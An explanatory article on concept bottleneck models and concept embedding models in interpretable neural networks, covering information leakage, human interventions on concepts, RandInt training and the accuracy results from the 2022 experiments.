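# Concept embedding models and soft concept representations in interpretable neural networks

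## Concept bottleneck models and the limits of scalar concepts

A concept-based neural network first predicts a set of concepts, which are properties a person can name and check, such as whether the bird in a photograph has black wings. It then uses those concepts to predict a label, such as the bird's species. An ordinary deep network predicts the species directly from pixels, and the numbers in its intermediate layers have no agreed meaning. In a concept-based network, a user can see which properties went into a prediction and correct the wrong ones. Early concept-based networks mostly used a single number for each concept. Concept embedding models, which date from 2022, use a vector (a list of numbers) instead, because researchers ran into problems with single numbers.

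The two-step idea predates modern deep learning. Systems from 2009 used named attributes to recognise faces and animals, but end-to-end networks soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea by resizing one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept and adding a training loss that pulls each unit towards the annotated value of its concept.

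A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has two parts. The concept encoder g takes the input x and outputs one number for each of k concepts. The label predictor f takes those k numbers and outputs the label, so the prediction is f(g(x)). The numbers are called a bottleneck because f receives no other information about the input. Training requires examples with both concept annotations c and a label y, but at test time the model needs only x.

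Suppose a CBM has three concepts: "black wings", "black beak" and "large". Such a model could use size to tell crows from ravens, an example from *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero et al., 2022). It would predict a crow if a black bird with a black beak is medium-sized, and a raven if it is large.

Most experiments on these models use bird photographs from the CUB dataset, which contains 11,788 pictures of 200 species. Koh and colleagues used 112 yes-or-no attributes as concepts. Because the original annotations are noisy, they took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows were annotated "black wings", for example, every crow received that label. All training photographs of a species therefore have the same concept labels, which is convenient for training but a problem for some later tests.

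### Training and correcting a bottleneck

There are three usual ways to train the two halves, all of which minimise a loss L, a number that grows as a prediction moves away from the true value. Independent training fits the encoder by minimising L(g(x), c) and separately fits the label predictor by minimising L(f(c), y), so f learns from the true concepts and receives predicted ones only at test time. Sequential training fits the encoder in the same way, freezes it, and then fits the label predictor by minimising L(f(g(x)), y), so f learns from the encoder's actual outputs. Joint training fits both halves at once by minimising L(f(g(x)), y) + λ·L(g(x), c), where the constant λ sets the weight of the concept loss. When λ is near zero, the model is an ordinary network, and as λ grows very large, it approaches the sequential version.

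Koh and colleagues tried all three on CUB and on 36,369 knee x-rays. Each x-ray's label is an osteoarthritis severity grade from 0 to 3, and the ten concepts are clinical signs such as bone spurs. For the x-rays they report root mean square error, which is roughly the typical distance between the predicted and true grades.

| Training | The label predictor learns from | Species error on CUB | Grade error on x-rays |
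|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | true concepts | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | outputs of a frozen encoder | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | outputs of an encoder still in training | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | no concepts at all | 17.5% | 0.441 |

The bottleneck did not reduce performance on the x-rays, which is perhaps unsurprising, since radiologists assign the grade by looking at the same signs the model uses as concepts. On the birds it lowered accuracy by two to seven percentage points, and joint training recovered most of the gap because the label loss could reshape the concept outputs. The main question of the following year was whether those outputs still represented the concepts they were named after.

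The advantage of a CBM over an ordinary network is that a person can intervene by setting a concept's value at test time, and the model then recomputes the label. If the encoder has missed that a bird is large, a birdwatcher can set "large" to true, and the prediction should change from crow to raven. "Intervenability" is the extent to which label accuracy rises as a person sets more concepts to their true values. On the x-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On CUB, Koh and colleagues corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, and had to correct several groups before accuracy rose much. They called these results optimistic because they simulated an expert who never makes a mistake.

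On the x-rays, independent models were slightly worse than the others before any correction and better after all ten concepts were corrected, which makes sense because their label predictor had trained only on true values. Also on the x-rays, a joint model with λ at 0.01 became slightly worse when it received the true concepts, so a label predictor can evidently come to depend on something in the encoder's outputs that the true concepts do not contain.

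### Hard, soft and logit concepts

A scalar concept can reach the label predictor in three forms. The encoder's last layer computes a logit, an unbounded score that is positive when the concept is more likely present than absent. The sigmoid function converts the logit into a probability between 0 and 1, and thresholding the probability at 0.5 gives a value of 0 or 1. A model that passes on the logit uses logit concepts, one that passes on the probability uses soft concepts, and one that passes on the thresholded value uses hard concepts. If the logit for "black wings" is 0.85 in one photograph and 2.2 in another, the probabilities are about 0.7 and 0.9, and the hard value is 1 in both.

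Passing on logits instead of soft concepts improves accuracy but makes interventions less effective. The sequential and joint CUB models in the table pass on logits. No logit naturally corresponds to "true", so Koh and colleagues intervened by setting the score to the 95th percentile of its training values, or to the 5th for "false". When they retrained the joint model with soft concepts, interventions worked better, but the species error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They suspected that the sigmoid makes optimisation harder. Another possible reason is that logits can carry more information that a concept's name does not cover.

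### When the concepts do not settle the label

Without the concept "large", the concept set is incomplete. Crows and ravens then have the same concepts, black wings and a black beak, so no label predictor that receives only the true concept values can separate them.

Conditional mutual information measures how incomplete a concept set is. The mutual information I(A;B) is the average reduction in uncertainty about A, in bits, from learning B, and it is zero when the two are independent. The conditional version, I(Y;X|C), is the information the input X adds about the label Y once the true concepts C are known. The concept set is complete exactly when I(Y;X|C) = 0.

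Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of crows, ravens and goldfinches. Goldfinches have black wings but no black beak, so their concepts identify them. For the other two thirds of the photographs, crow and raven are equally likely given the concepts, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. If the photograph always determines the species, then I(Y;X|C) = 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0, or about 0.67 bits. The best possible accuracy from true concepts is also two thirds, because a classifier can identify every goldfinch but, on average, only half of the crows and ravens. Adding "large" back reduces the missing information to zero and raises the best possible accuracy to 100%.

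Real datasets rarely include a complete set of concepts, because annotation is expensive and nobody can be sure in advance which properties a task will need. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) treats incompleteness as the normal case and trains CBMs on CUB with varying numbers of concepts. Missing concepts harmed independently trained models the most. The label predictors in these models are trained only on true concept values.

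### Leakage

Sequential and joint models get around a missing concept more easily, and the way they do it is called leakage: a concept's representation carries information beyond what the concept's true value conveys. Espinosa Zarlenga gives the two usual forms as inequalities. Write Cᵢ for the true value of concept i and Ĉᵢ for the model's representation of it. There is task leakage when

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y),

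so that the representation says more about the label than the concept itself does. There is inter-concept leakage when

I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ),

so that the representation of one concept says more about a different concept j than the truth about the first would.

A single soft probability can leak information about both the label and another concept. In the earlier model without "large", the encoder might output 0.7 for "black wings" on every crow and 0.9 on every raven, perhaps because the bigger bird fills more of the picture with black. A user would read either number as "true". The true concept Cᵢ is the same for all crows and ravens, so I(Cᵢ; Y) is zero. The predicted probability Ĉᵢ has a different value for each species, so I(Ĉᵢ; Y) is one bit. It also reveals whether the bird is large, which the true wing colour does not.

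Even a linear label predictor can use this. For example, it could compute 50 × (p − 0.8) from the wing probability p and answer "raven" when the result is positive. Crows then score −5 and ravens +5, so the predictor classifies both species perfectly. The user sees the same explanation for both birds. But if a birdwatcher correctly confirms that a crow's wings are black by setting p to 1, the score rises to +10 and the model's answer changes from "crow" to "raven".

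*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage slightly differently, as I(Y; Ĉ | C), the information that soft concepts add about the label once the hard ones are known. Both definitions give one bit in the crow and raven case, but they can give different results when the encoder is inaccurate. A noisy representation may lose so much information about its own concept that the first inequality fails, yet still carry some foreign information that the conditional definition would count. Later researchers have built several scores to estimate such quantities in trained networks.

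### The first evidence

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, looked for leakage by training CBMs on the knee x-rays with only one concept at a time. They compared these CBMs with an "oracle" that predicts the grade from the true value of that concept. If a CBM predicts the grade using only its concept, it should not beat the oracle by much.

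The joint models had much lower errors than the oracle. For the seventh concept, the oracle's error was 0.80 and the joint model's was 0.47. Across the ten concepts, the joint models' errors ranged from 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten. So the value for a single clinical concept contained most of the information the network needed to predict the grade. The independent models' errors were within about 0.01 of the oracle's on average. Margeloiu and colleagues grouped sequential models with independent ones as harmless, although in their results the sequential error is never above the oracle's and is about 0.05 lower on average. That small gap is consistent with what other researchers found shortly afterwards.

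Their other test used saliency maps, which estimate how strongly each pixel influences an output, to find where in the image a concept comes from. On CUB, the maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird and the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg, in independent models as well as joint ones. This evidence is weaker. Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that saliency methods may be poorly suited to the job. The majority vote in CUB also gives every crow the same concept labels, so any pixel that helps to identify a crow also helps to predict its leg colour, and the encoder has little reason to depend on the leg. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) makes a related point, that without tests on datasets with separate annotations for each image, one might wrongly conclude that CBMs are incapable of using the right features. The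 x-ray result does not have this problem because each x-ray was annotated separately.

Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only regime that works as claimed. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed that leakage also occurs in sequential training, even though the encoder never receives the task labels and so is not trained to encode information about them.

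The demonstration by Mahinpei and colleagues classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset as odd or even. The two concepts are "is a 4" and "is a 5", but the data contain no fours or fives. Both concepts are false for every image, so they carry no information and the expected accuracy is 50%. After the concept encoder was trained and frozen, a label predictor trained on its two probabilities reached 69%.

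A network decides whether a concept is present by drawing a boundary through the space of inputs, and the probability it outputs depends on how far an input lies from that boundary. Two images on the same side can lie at different distances, so the probability preserves part of the layout of the data. In the digit experiment, the output for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with position along the direction in which the images vary most, and that position alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

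Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) illustrated this with a two-dimensional example in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*. Four clouds of points lie at heights of about −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is "above the middle line", and the label alternates from one cloud to the next, so knowing whether a point is above the line doesn't help predict its label. Hard concepts gave 49.5% accuracy, which is chance level. Soft concepts gave 85.6%, because the four heights produce four different probabilities and a classifier can pick out the second and fourth.

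The amount of information that leaks depends on the form of the scalar. In another small dataset from Mahinpei and colleagues, the true concepts predict the label with 74.5% accuracy and the raw input predicts it with 99.3%. A sequential CBM reached 95.9% when the encoder's outputs were unbounded and 89.5% when they went through a sigmoid. With unbounded outputs, the encoder did little more than slightly bend the input space. Because of leakage, we cannot conclude that tremor and Parkinson's disease go together in the data just because a CBM predicts the disease well from its "increased tremor" output.

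### Remedies that failed or cost too much

Mahinpei and colleagues first ruled out sequential training as a remedy. They also ruled out concept whitening, which rotates a layer's activations so that each concept has its own axis and removes the correlations between axes. They tested it on the task of predicting whether a digit is below 4, with "is a 1" and "is a 2" as labelled concepts and "is a 3" left out. The activations were uncorrelated, as intended, but any of the three concepts could still be predicted from any of the axes. This is possible because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. The method also checks purity on a single summary number per concept, whereas the label predictor uses the fuller representation that this number summarizes.

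Thresholding concepts to 0 or 1 removes the distances, but some leakage can remain, because a wrong value still reveals something about the species if the encoder's mistakes depend on it. Lockhart and colleagues' claim that thresholding prevents leakage completely is therefore slightly too strong. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random boundaries through the digit images, called each one a concept, and found that a modest number of these meaningless concepts predicted odd or even well above chance, even in hard form. By the two inequalities this is not really leakage, since the true values of the random concepts contain the information themselves. But it shows that a successful prediction from hard concepts does not prove that the concepts are relevant.

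Thresholding also discards the encoder's uncertainty, which can be legitimate evidence. If the beak is in shadow, the label predictor should receive something weaker than "true". Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset where one class consists entirely of points with ambiguous concepts, and accuracy with hard concepts fell to 51.9%. They raised it to 95.2% by running the encoder many times with some of its neurons randomly switched off, thresholding each run and averaging the votes. On the four clouds, the same method stayed at chance, as it should. However, these are toy datasets, and the method does not solve the problem of missing concepts. For example, a crow and a raven with clearly black wings get the same unanimous vote. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) adds that independent training with hard concepts lowers accuracy because the encoder and label predictor cannot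 exchange information during training.

The models with the cleanest concepts are the least accurate when the concept set is incomplete, and the more accurate models get part of their accuracy from the confidence values. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* describes the same trade-off. Training the label predictor on concept probabilities improves label predictions but corrupts the concepts and makes them harder to intervene on.

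### Adding unlabelled units

If the concepts lack information the network needs, a side channel could carry it directly from the input to the label. Koh and colleagues had already considered this design, but warned that a person could then no longer cleanly correct a single concept, because the side channel might also carry information about that concept.

The Hybrid CBM is a more limited version of this idea. Its bottleneck adds γ units without concept labels to the k units that have them, and the label predictor receives all k + γ. Joint training alone determines what the extra units encode. The hope is that they will encode the information missing from the labelled concepts, such as the bird's size in the crow and raven case, so that each labelled unit encodes only its own concept.

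Mahinpei and colleagues tested that hope on artificial data with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the label is true if at least two of the concepts are. A model given only two of the concepts can be certain of the label when they agree but must guess when they differ, which caps its accuracy at 75%. A network trained on the true values of two concepts reached that cap, with an AUC of 0.875. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) A joint CBM with two soft units, and no unit for the third concept, reached an AUC of 0.999. Each of its two units predicted the third concept with an AUC of around 0.75.

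An added unlabelled unit did not reliably learn the missing concept. Across repeated runs, it predicted that concept with an AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4, and in some runs it carried information about the two labelled concepts instead. The labelled units also remained impure. Even in a model with all three concepts labelled, each unit predicted the other units' concepts with an AUC above 0.6. The joint loss does not specify which information each unit should encode.

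Hybrid CBMs do recover accuracy. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues gave them many extra units, the models matched the accuracy of ordinary networks, but interventions had little effect on their predictions. In the bird example, a free unit that separates crows from ravens can also separate both from goldfinches, and the label predictor may then put nearly all its weight on that unit. If a user corrects "black beak", the displayed concept changes but the predicted species does not.

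Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attributed the problem to the extra units not belonging to any specific concept, so correcting a concept cannot change them. A better design would need to give the network capacity for information the annotations leave out and tie that capacity to individual concepts. Then, when a birdwatcher sets "black wings" to true or false, everything the label predictor receives for that concept would change with it.

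## How a concept embedding model works

The concept embedding model (CEM) gives each concept extra capacity by representing it with vectors instead of a single number. In the 2022 design by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, the network produces two vectors per concept for each image, one representing the concept as true and the other as false. The concept's probability determines how much of each vector reaches the label predictor.

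A single vector per concept would be hard to correct. If the network misjudged a bird's size, a birdwatcher would know that "large" should be true, but not which list of numbers represents a large bird. With two vectors per concept, the network has already computed one for "large" and one for "not large", so the birdwatcher only has to choose the right one.

### From the image to the label

The first part of a CEM, the backbone, is an ordinary image network that turns the image x into a short list of numbers h. All the concepts share this list, which is called the latent code ("latent" because none of its entries has an agreed meaning). For bird photographs, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer image network, and changed its last layer to output 16 numbers.

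Each concept i then has two generators of its own, which compute its two vectors from the code:

c⁺ᵢ = a(W⁺ᵢh + b⁺ᵢ)

c⁻ᵢ = a(W⁻ᵢh + b⁻ᵢ)

The network learns the matrices W and the offsets b. The function a is a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones towards zero. Each vector has m entries, and m was 16 in the image experiments. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues kept each generator to one layer, though it could be deeper, because a model with a hundred concepts needs two hundred generators.

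A scoring function then places the two vectors end to end and computes the concept probability from all 2m entries:

pᵢ = σ(w · [c⁺ᵢ, c⁻ᵢ] + b)

Here σ is the sigmoid. The weights w and the offset b are the same for every concept, which saves parameters, so the generators have to adapt to the shared scoring function. For example, if a high first entry in the c⁺ for "large" raises the probability of "large", a high first entry in the c⁺ for "black beak" also raises the probability of "black beak".

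The probability then mixes the two vectors into the concept embedding:

ĉᵢ = pᵢc⁺ᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)c⁻ᵢ

The result lies on the line between the two vectors, near c⁺ when the model is confident that the concept is present and near c⁻ when the model is confident that it is absent. The model then joins the k concept embeddings into one list of k·m numbers and passes it to the label predictor. With the 112 concepts of CUB, the bottleneck has 1,792 units, compared with 112 in a scalar CBM. The label predictor is a single linear layer that scores each species by taking a weighted sum of the units and adding a bias. The species with the highest score is the prediction.

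The user sees none of these vectors. As in a scalar CBM, the explanation is the list of k concept probabilities.

### What the loss supervises

The backbone, the generators, the scoring function and the label predictor all train together. The loss is

L = L_label(y, f(ĉ)) + α · L_concept(c, p)

where both terms are cross-entropies, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The constant α has the same role as λ in a jointly trained CBM. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues set it to 5 on CUB and to 1 on their other datasets.

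This loss compares the concept annotations only with the probabilities p, not with the embeddings ĉ that the label predictor receives. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) point out in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* that the embeddings can therefore pass an arbitrary amount of information from the image to the label, as long as they still predict the concept.

In the CUB model, the code h and the "true" vector c⁺ of each concept both have 16 entries, so W⁺ is a square matrix. Because the leaky ReLU is invertible, the entire code can be recovered from a single concept's c⁺ unless W⁺ happens to have no inverse. The architecture therefore allows the vector for "black beak" to carry information about more than beaks, although training may not use this capacity in full.

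### Correcting a concept

To intervene on a concept, a person sets its probability to 1 or 0 and the model recomputes the mixture. Suppose the model gives "large" a probability of 0.1, so the embedding is 0.1c⁺ + 0.9c⁻. The birdwatcher, who knows that the bird is large, sets the probability to 1, and the embedding becomes c⁺. A logit CBM has no equally obvious value to set for "true".

Correcting a concept in a concept embedding model replaces all m entries for that concept, whereas a correction in a Hybrid CBM leaves the unlabelled units unchanged. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared the two designs, they gave the Hybrid CBM k(m − 1) unlabelled units so that both bottlenecks had k·m units and differed in how those units were tied to concepts.

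### Two photographs with the same explanation

A small example shows what a user can and cannot learn from the concept probabilities. Take a CEM with a single concept, "large", and vectors of two entries (m = 2). It tells ravens from crows, with a positive score for "raven" and a negative one for "crow". For a photograph of a raven, it computes

c⁺ = (2, 0), c⁻ = (0, 1), p = 0.1.

The scoring function could have weights of (1, 0, 0, 0) on the four entries and an offset of −4.2, which give a logit of −2.2 and a probability of about 0.1. This probability is too low, since ravens are large. The mixture is 0.1 × (2, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 1) = (0.2, 0.9). With label weights of (1, −1) and a bias of 1, the score is 0.2 − 0.9 + 1 = 0.3, so the model predicts "raven".

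The second photograph shows a crow. Its c⁺ is also (2, 0), but its c⁻ is (0, 3). The entry that changed has a scoring weight of zero, so p is still 0.1. The mixture is now (0.2, 2.7) and the score is −1.5, so the model predicts "crow". The user sees "large: 10%" next to both photographs, even though the model gives them different labels.

Doing this can lower the network's training loss. The crow is not large, so its concept loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, whether the last entry of c⁻ is 1 or 3. If the model converts its score into a probability with a sigmoid, the label loss for the crow falls from 0.85 to 0.20 when that entry rises from 1 to 3. The entry might reflect the shape of the tail, which is a wedge in ravens and a fan in crows. Tail shape helps identify the species, but it isn't size, and it isn't included in any concept probability.

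The scores after a correction are as follows.

| Value of "large" | Score for the raven photograph | Score for the crow photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted, p = 0.1 | 0.3 | −1.5 |
| Set to true, p = 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Set to false, p = 0 | 0 | −2 |

Setting "large" to true removes the difference only because the two photographs have the same c⁺. Setting it to false leaves a difference of 2, even though the only concept now has the same value for both photographs. This is because an intervention chooses between two vectors whose contents depend on the image. If the crow's c⁺ had been (2, 4), its probability would still have been 0.1, but setting "large" to true would have given a score of 2 − 4 + 1 = −1, and the model would have answered "crow" for a bird the user had just marked as large.

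The size of a correction's effect also varies from image to image. If u is the vector of label weights for one concept, changing that concept from false to true moves the score by u · (c⁺ − c⁻), which is 3 for the raven photograph and 5 for the crow photograph. In a scalar CBM with a linear label predictor, the same change always moves the score by a fixed weight, which a user can read off the model. A CEM's label predictor is linear too, but its weights apply to unnamed entries, so a user can't read off how much "large" counts towards "raven" in general. In some images, u · (c⁺ − c⁻) could be close to zero, so the correction would have no visible effect.

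### RandInt

Joint training alone does little to prevent such ineffective corrections. Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how the loss would change if the weight changed slightly. The mixture scales the direct gradient of the label loss by p for c⁺ and by 1 − p for c⁻. For the raven photograph, p is wrongly 0.1, so c⁻ receives 90% of this gradient and c⁺, the vector a birdwatcher would select, receives only 10%. Training on that image therefore mostly improves the "not large" vector, even though the bird is large.

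Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues address this with RandInt, short for random interventions. At each training step, each concept has an independent chance, p_int, of having its predicted probability replaced with its true value. They set p_int to 0.25, so on CUB RandInt replaces the predictions for an average of 28 of the 112 concepts, chosen anew at each step. At test time, RandInt is off and the model uses its own probabilities unless a person intervenes.

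When RandInt sets "large" to true for the raven, the mixture is exactly c⁺, so the label loss updates c⁺, which matches the true concept value, but not c⁻. The concept loss still uses the predicted probability p and updates both vectors. In an ordinary step, the label loss can also change p, because the mixture depends on p. In a RandInt step, a constant replaces p in the mixture, so the label loss cannot distort the concept probability.

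Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compare RandInt to dropout, a common technique that switches off random neurons during training, because both amount to training a very large number of related models and averaging them. They chose a probability of 0.25 after trying several values on CUB. Higher values made corrections more effective but slightly reduced accuracy when no corrections were made. Most of the improvement in corrections had occurred by about 0.25.

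RandInt does less for scalar CBMs. If a scalar model replaces its prediction for "large" with the true value, the label predictor receives a constant, so the encoder gets no gradient from the label loss for that concept. In a CEM, the true value selects a vector that the generators produced, so the label loss still trains them. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues expected RandInt to make a scalar model's label predictor rely less on each concept when the concept set is incomplete, and to resemble independent training when the set is complete and p_int is close to 1. When they tried RandInt on the other models, it slightly improved interventions on CUB but made them worse on CelebA. CelebA is a dataset of celebrity faces, and they had withheld two of the eight attributes that determine the label.

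RandInt may also improve corrections through an unwanted effect on how much information about the species each vector contains. Parisini and colleagues call a vector "aligned" if it matches the concept's true value, so c⁺ is aligned for a raven and c⁻ is aligned for a crow. In a RandInt step, label feedback reaches only the aligned vector, so the generators can reduce the loss by putting more information about the species into aligned vectors than into unaligned ones. A correction to the true value would then raise accuracy partly because it selects the vector with more of this information, even if the label predictor makes little use of size. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage and suggest that mechanisms like it may help explain why CEMs trained with RandInt respond well to corrections.

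RandInt chooses concepts at random and has no separate term that rewards the model for using a correction well. IntCEM, a successor introduced in *Learning to Receive Help* (2023), tries to address these limitations.

### Input-dependent and fixed embeddings

The vectors in a CEM depend on the input, because the generators compute new ones for each image. A model could instead learn one fixed vector for each concept value, such as v⁺ for "large" and v⁻ for "not large", and use the same two vectors for every image.

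If the two vectors in the two-photograph example are the same for every image, the image can affect the score only through p, the probability of "large". Let v⁺ = (2, 0) and v⁻ = (0, 1), and keep the label weights of (1, −1) and the bias of 1. The mixture is (2p, 1 − p), so the score is 2p − (1 − p) + 1 = 3p. Every photograph with a probability of 0.1 now gets a score of 0.3, and every photograph where a user sets "large" to true (p = 1) gets a score of 3.

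But if the vectors are fixed, the embedding has no advantage over a single number. A scalar CBM with a weight of 3 on a soft concept would compute the same score, 3p. The same holds for embeddings of any length, because the mixture equals v⁻ + p(v⁺ − v⁻) and only p varies between images. The model can still leak information through the exact value of p, as soft CBMs do, until a correction sets p to 0 or 1. The extra capacity of a CEM therefore comes from letting the vectors depend on the image, not from making the representation longer.

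Computing vectors from each input matters most when the concept set is incomplete. If "large" is missing, a model with fixed vectors can only guess between crows and ravens once a user has set the other concepts to their true values. A CEM's vectors for "black wings" can still differ between the two species after the correction, because the model computes them from each photograph. Keeping this information from the image helps if the user wants the right species, but it will mislead a user who expects a corrected concept to contain only the corrected value.

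Setting a concept in a scalar CBM removes its dependence on the image, but in a CEM the vector the user selects still depends on the image. De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *V-CEM*, see this as a problem mainly for images unlike those in the training data. A badly degraded photograph, for example, produces degraded versions of both of the concept's vectors, and the user can only choose between them.

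Their model, the variational concept embedding model (V-CEM), uses both kinds of vector. It computes an input-dependent embedding for ordinary predictions and learns a fixed vector for each concept value, μ⁺ and μ⁻. An extra loss term pulls each embedding towards the fixed vector that matches the concept's value. When a user corrects a concept, V-CEM replaces the embedding that came from the image with the fixed vector for the corrected value. If μ⁻ were (0, 2) in the two-photograph example, setting "large" to false would give 0 − 2 + 1 = −1 for both photographs, whereas the CEM gives 0 and −2. When the weight on the extra loss term is zero, the term doesn't constrain the embeddings and the model behaves like a CEM. As the weight grows, the model approaches a CBM.

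*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between "dynamic" and "global" embeddings. Its model, MixCEM, adds an input-dependent part to a fixed vector and shrinks the input-dependent part when it is uncertain about the concept.

### Parameters and running time

A CEM has more parameters than a scalar CBM built on the same code h. Let d be the length of h and l the number of labels. The scalar CBM needs d weights and one bias for each concept, and its label predictor needs k weights and one bias for each label. The counts below use the CUB settings of k = 112, m = 16, d = 16 and l = 200, and exclude the backbone.

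| Part | Scalar CBM | CEM |
|---|---|---|
| Concept layers | k(d + 1) = 1,904 | 2km(d + 1) + 2m + 1 = 60,961 |
| Label predictor | l(k + 1) = 22,600 | l(km + 1) = 358,600 |
| Total | 24,504 | 419,561 |

The CEM has about 395,000 more parameters, mostly in the label predictor, which has 16 weights per concept for each species instead of one. This adds less than 2% to the roughly 21 million parameters of ResNet-34. The increase would matter more with a small backbone, or with thousands of concepts and labels, because the size of the label predictor grows with the product of k, m and l.

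Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues varied the vector length m on CUB and CelebA and found that performance levelled off at about 8 to 16 entries, so there is little reason to make the vectors much longer. The current PyTorch Concepts implementation, *torch_concepts.nn.ConceptEmbeddingModel*, defaults to 16.

The extra layers also add computing time. On CUB and CelebA, each pass through the training data took less than 10% longer for a CEM than for a scalar CBM, and the number of passes before training stopped did not differ significantly. RandInt adds almost no time, since it only overwrites some of the probabilities at random. For prediction on CUB, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) measured 1.437 milliseconds per image for a CEM and 1.386 for a scalar CBM, a difference of about 4%.

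## What the 2022 experiments found on accuracy, alignment and correction

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues presented the CEM in 2022 as the first concept-based model that does not need to compromise between accuracy, interpretability and response to corrections. Their experiments support the claim about accuracy fairly well. The evidence on interpretability is less clear, because on several of the tests an embedding can score well for containing its concept even if it also contains other information.

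### Datasets and baselines

Three of the five datasets are artificial, with 3,000 examples each. In XOR, the input is a point in a unit square, the two concepts are whether each coordinate exceeds 0.5, and the label is true when exactly one concept is true. In Trigonometric, the model receives seven features computed from three hidden random numbers. The concepts are whether each hidden number is positive, and the label is whether the first two add up to more than zero.

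In Dot, the model receives the sum and difference of two random vectors in the plane, v₁ and v₂. The two concepts are whether v₁ points broadly towards (1, 1) and whether v₂ points broadly towards (−1, −1). The label is whether v₁ and v₂ point in broadly the same direction.

The other two datasets consist of photographs. CUB has its usual 112 concepts and 200 species, and its concept set is complete. For CelebA, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues took the eight face attributes that split the data most evenly and made each of the 256 possible combinations a class. They gave the models only six of the eight attributes as concepts and kept every twelfth photograph, which left about 16,900.

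The 2022 experiments compared the CEM with jointly trained Boolean, soft and Hybrid CBMs (a Boolean CBM passes on hard concepts) and with a concept-free network, which was the Hybrid CBM with the weight of the concept loss set to zero. All the models had the same backbone and a linear label predictor. The Hybrid CBM and the concept-free network had as many bottleneck units as the CEM, while the Boolean and soft CBMs had one unit per concept. Each result is an average over five random seeds.

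### Accuracy

| Label accuracy (%) | Concept-free | Boolean CBM | Soft CBM | Hybrid CBM | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 99.33 | 51.33 | 51.42 | 99.23 | 99.17 |
| Trigonometric | 98.47 | 77.77 | 98.37 | 98.67 | 98.43 |
| Dot | 97.57 | 48.00 | 48.17 | 96.67 | 97.13 |
| CUB | 73.41 | 67.11 | 72.98 | 70.70 | 77.11 |
| CelebA | 26.80 | 24.23 | 25.07 | 30.24 | 30.63 |

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that the CEM beats scalar CBMs by up to 45 points (on Dot) and the concept-free network on CelebA by 5 points. The gaps are 49 and 3.8 points when calculated from the values in their appendix.

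The scalar models fail on XOR because no linear label predictor can solve it from two scalar concepts. Such a predictor computes a score, w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b, and outputs "true" when the score is positive. When both concepts are false, the label is false, so b must be negative. When only one is true, the label is true, so w₁ + b and w₂ + b must both be positive. Adding these two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and since b is negative, w₁ + w₂ + b is positive too. But that is the score when both concepts are true, and it should be negative because the label is false. A linear predictor could still get three of the four combinations right. But cross-entropy on balanced XOR data is lowest when both weights are zero, so the trained models do little better than guessing.

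With embeddings, the label predictor can stay linear because the network can compute the non-linear part earlier. XOR equals c₁ + c₂ − 2c₁c₂, so it is enough for one entry of one embedding to contain the product c₁c₂, which depends on both concepts. If each embedding varied only with its own concept's coordinate, the score would be a sum of one term per coordinate, and no such sum can exceed 75% accuracy on this task. The CEM's 99.17% accuracy therefore implies that at least one embedding also varies with the other concept.

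XOR is also a harsh test of scalar concepts because the failure comes from the linear label predictor. The concepts are complete, and a scalar CBM with one hidden layer in its label predictor could solve XOR from their true values.

In Trigonometric, the true concepts determine the label when the first two hidden numbers have the same sign, but both labels are equally likely when the signs differ, so the best possible accuracy from true concepts is 75%. The Boolean model scored close to that. The soft model matched the CEM without using embeddings, because the probability it assigns to a number being positive rises with the number, and a linear predictor can compare the sum of two such probabilities with 1. This is the same leakage through confidence that Mahinpei and colleagues had found.

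On Dot, the label is more likely to be true when exactly one concept is true, as in XOR. Even a non-linear predictor could reach only 75% accuracy from the true concepts. The 49-point gap therefore comes partly from information missing from the concepts and partly from using a linear predictor.

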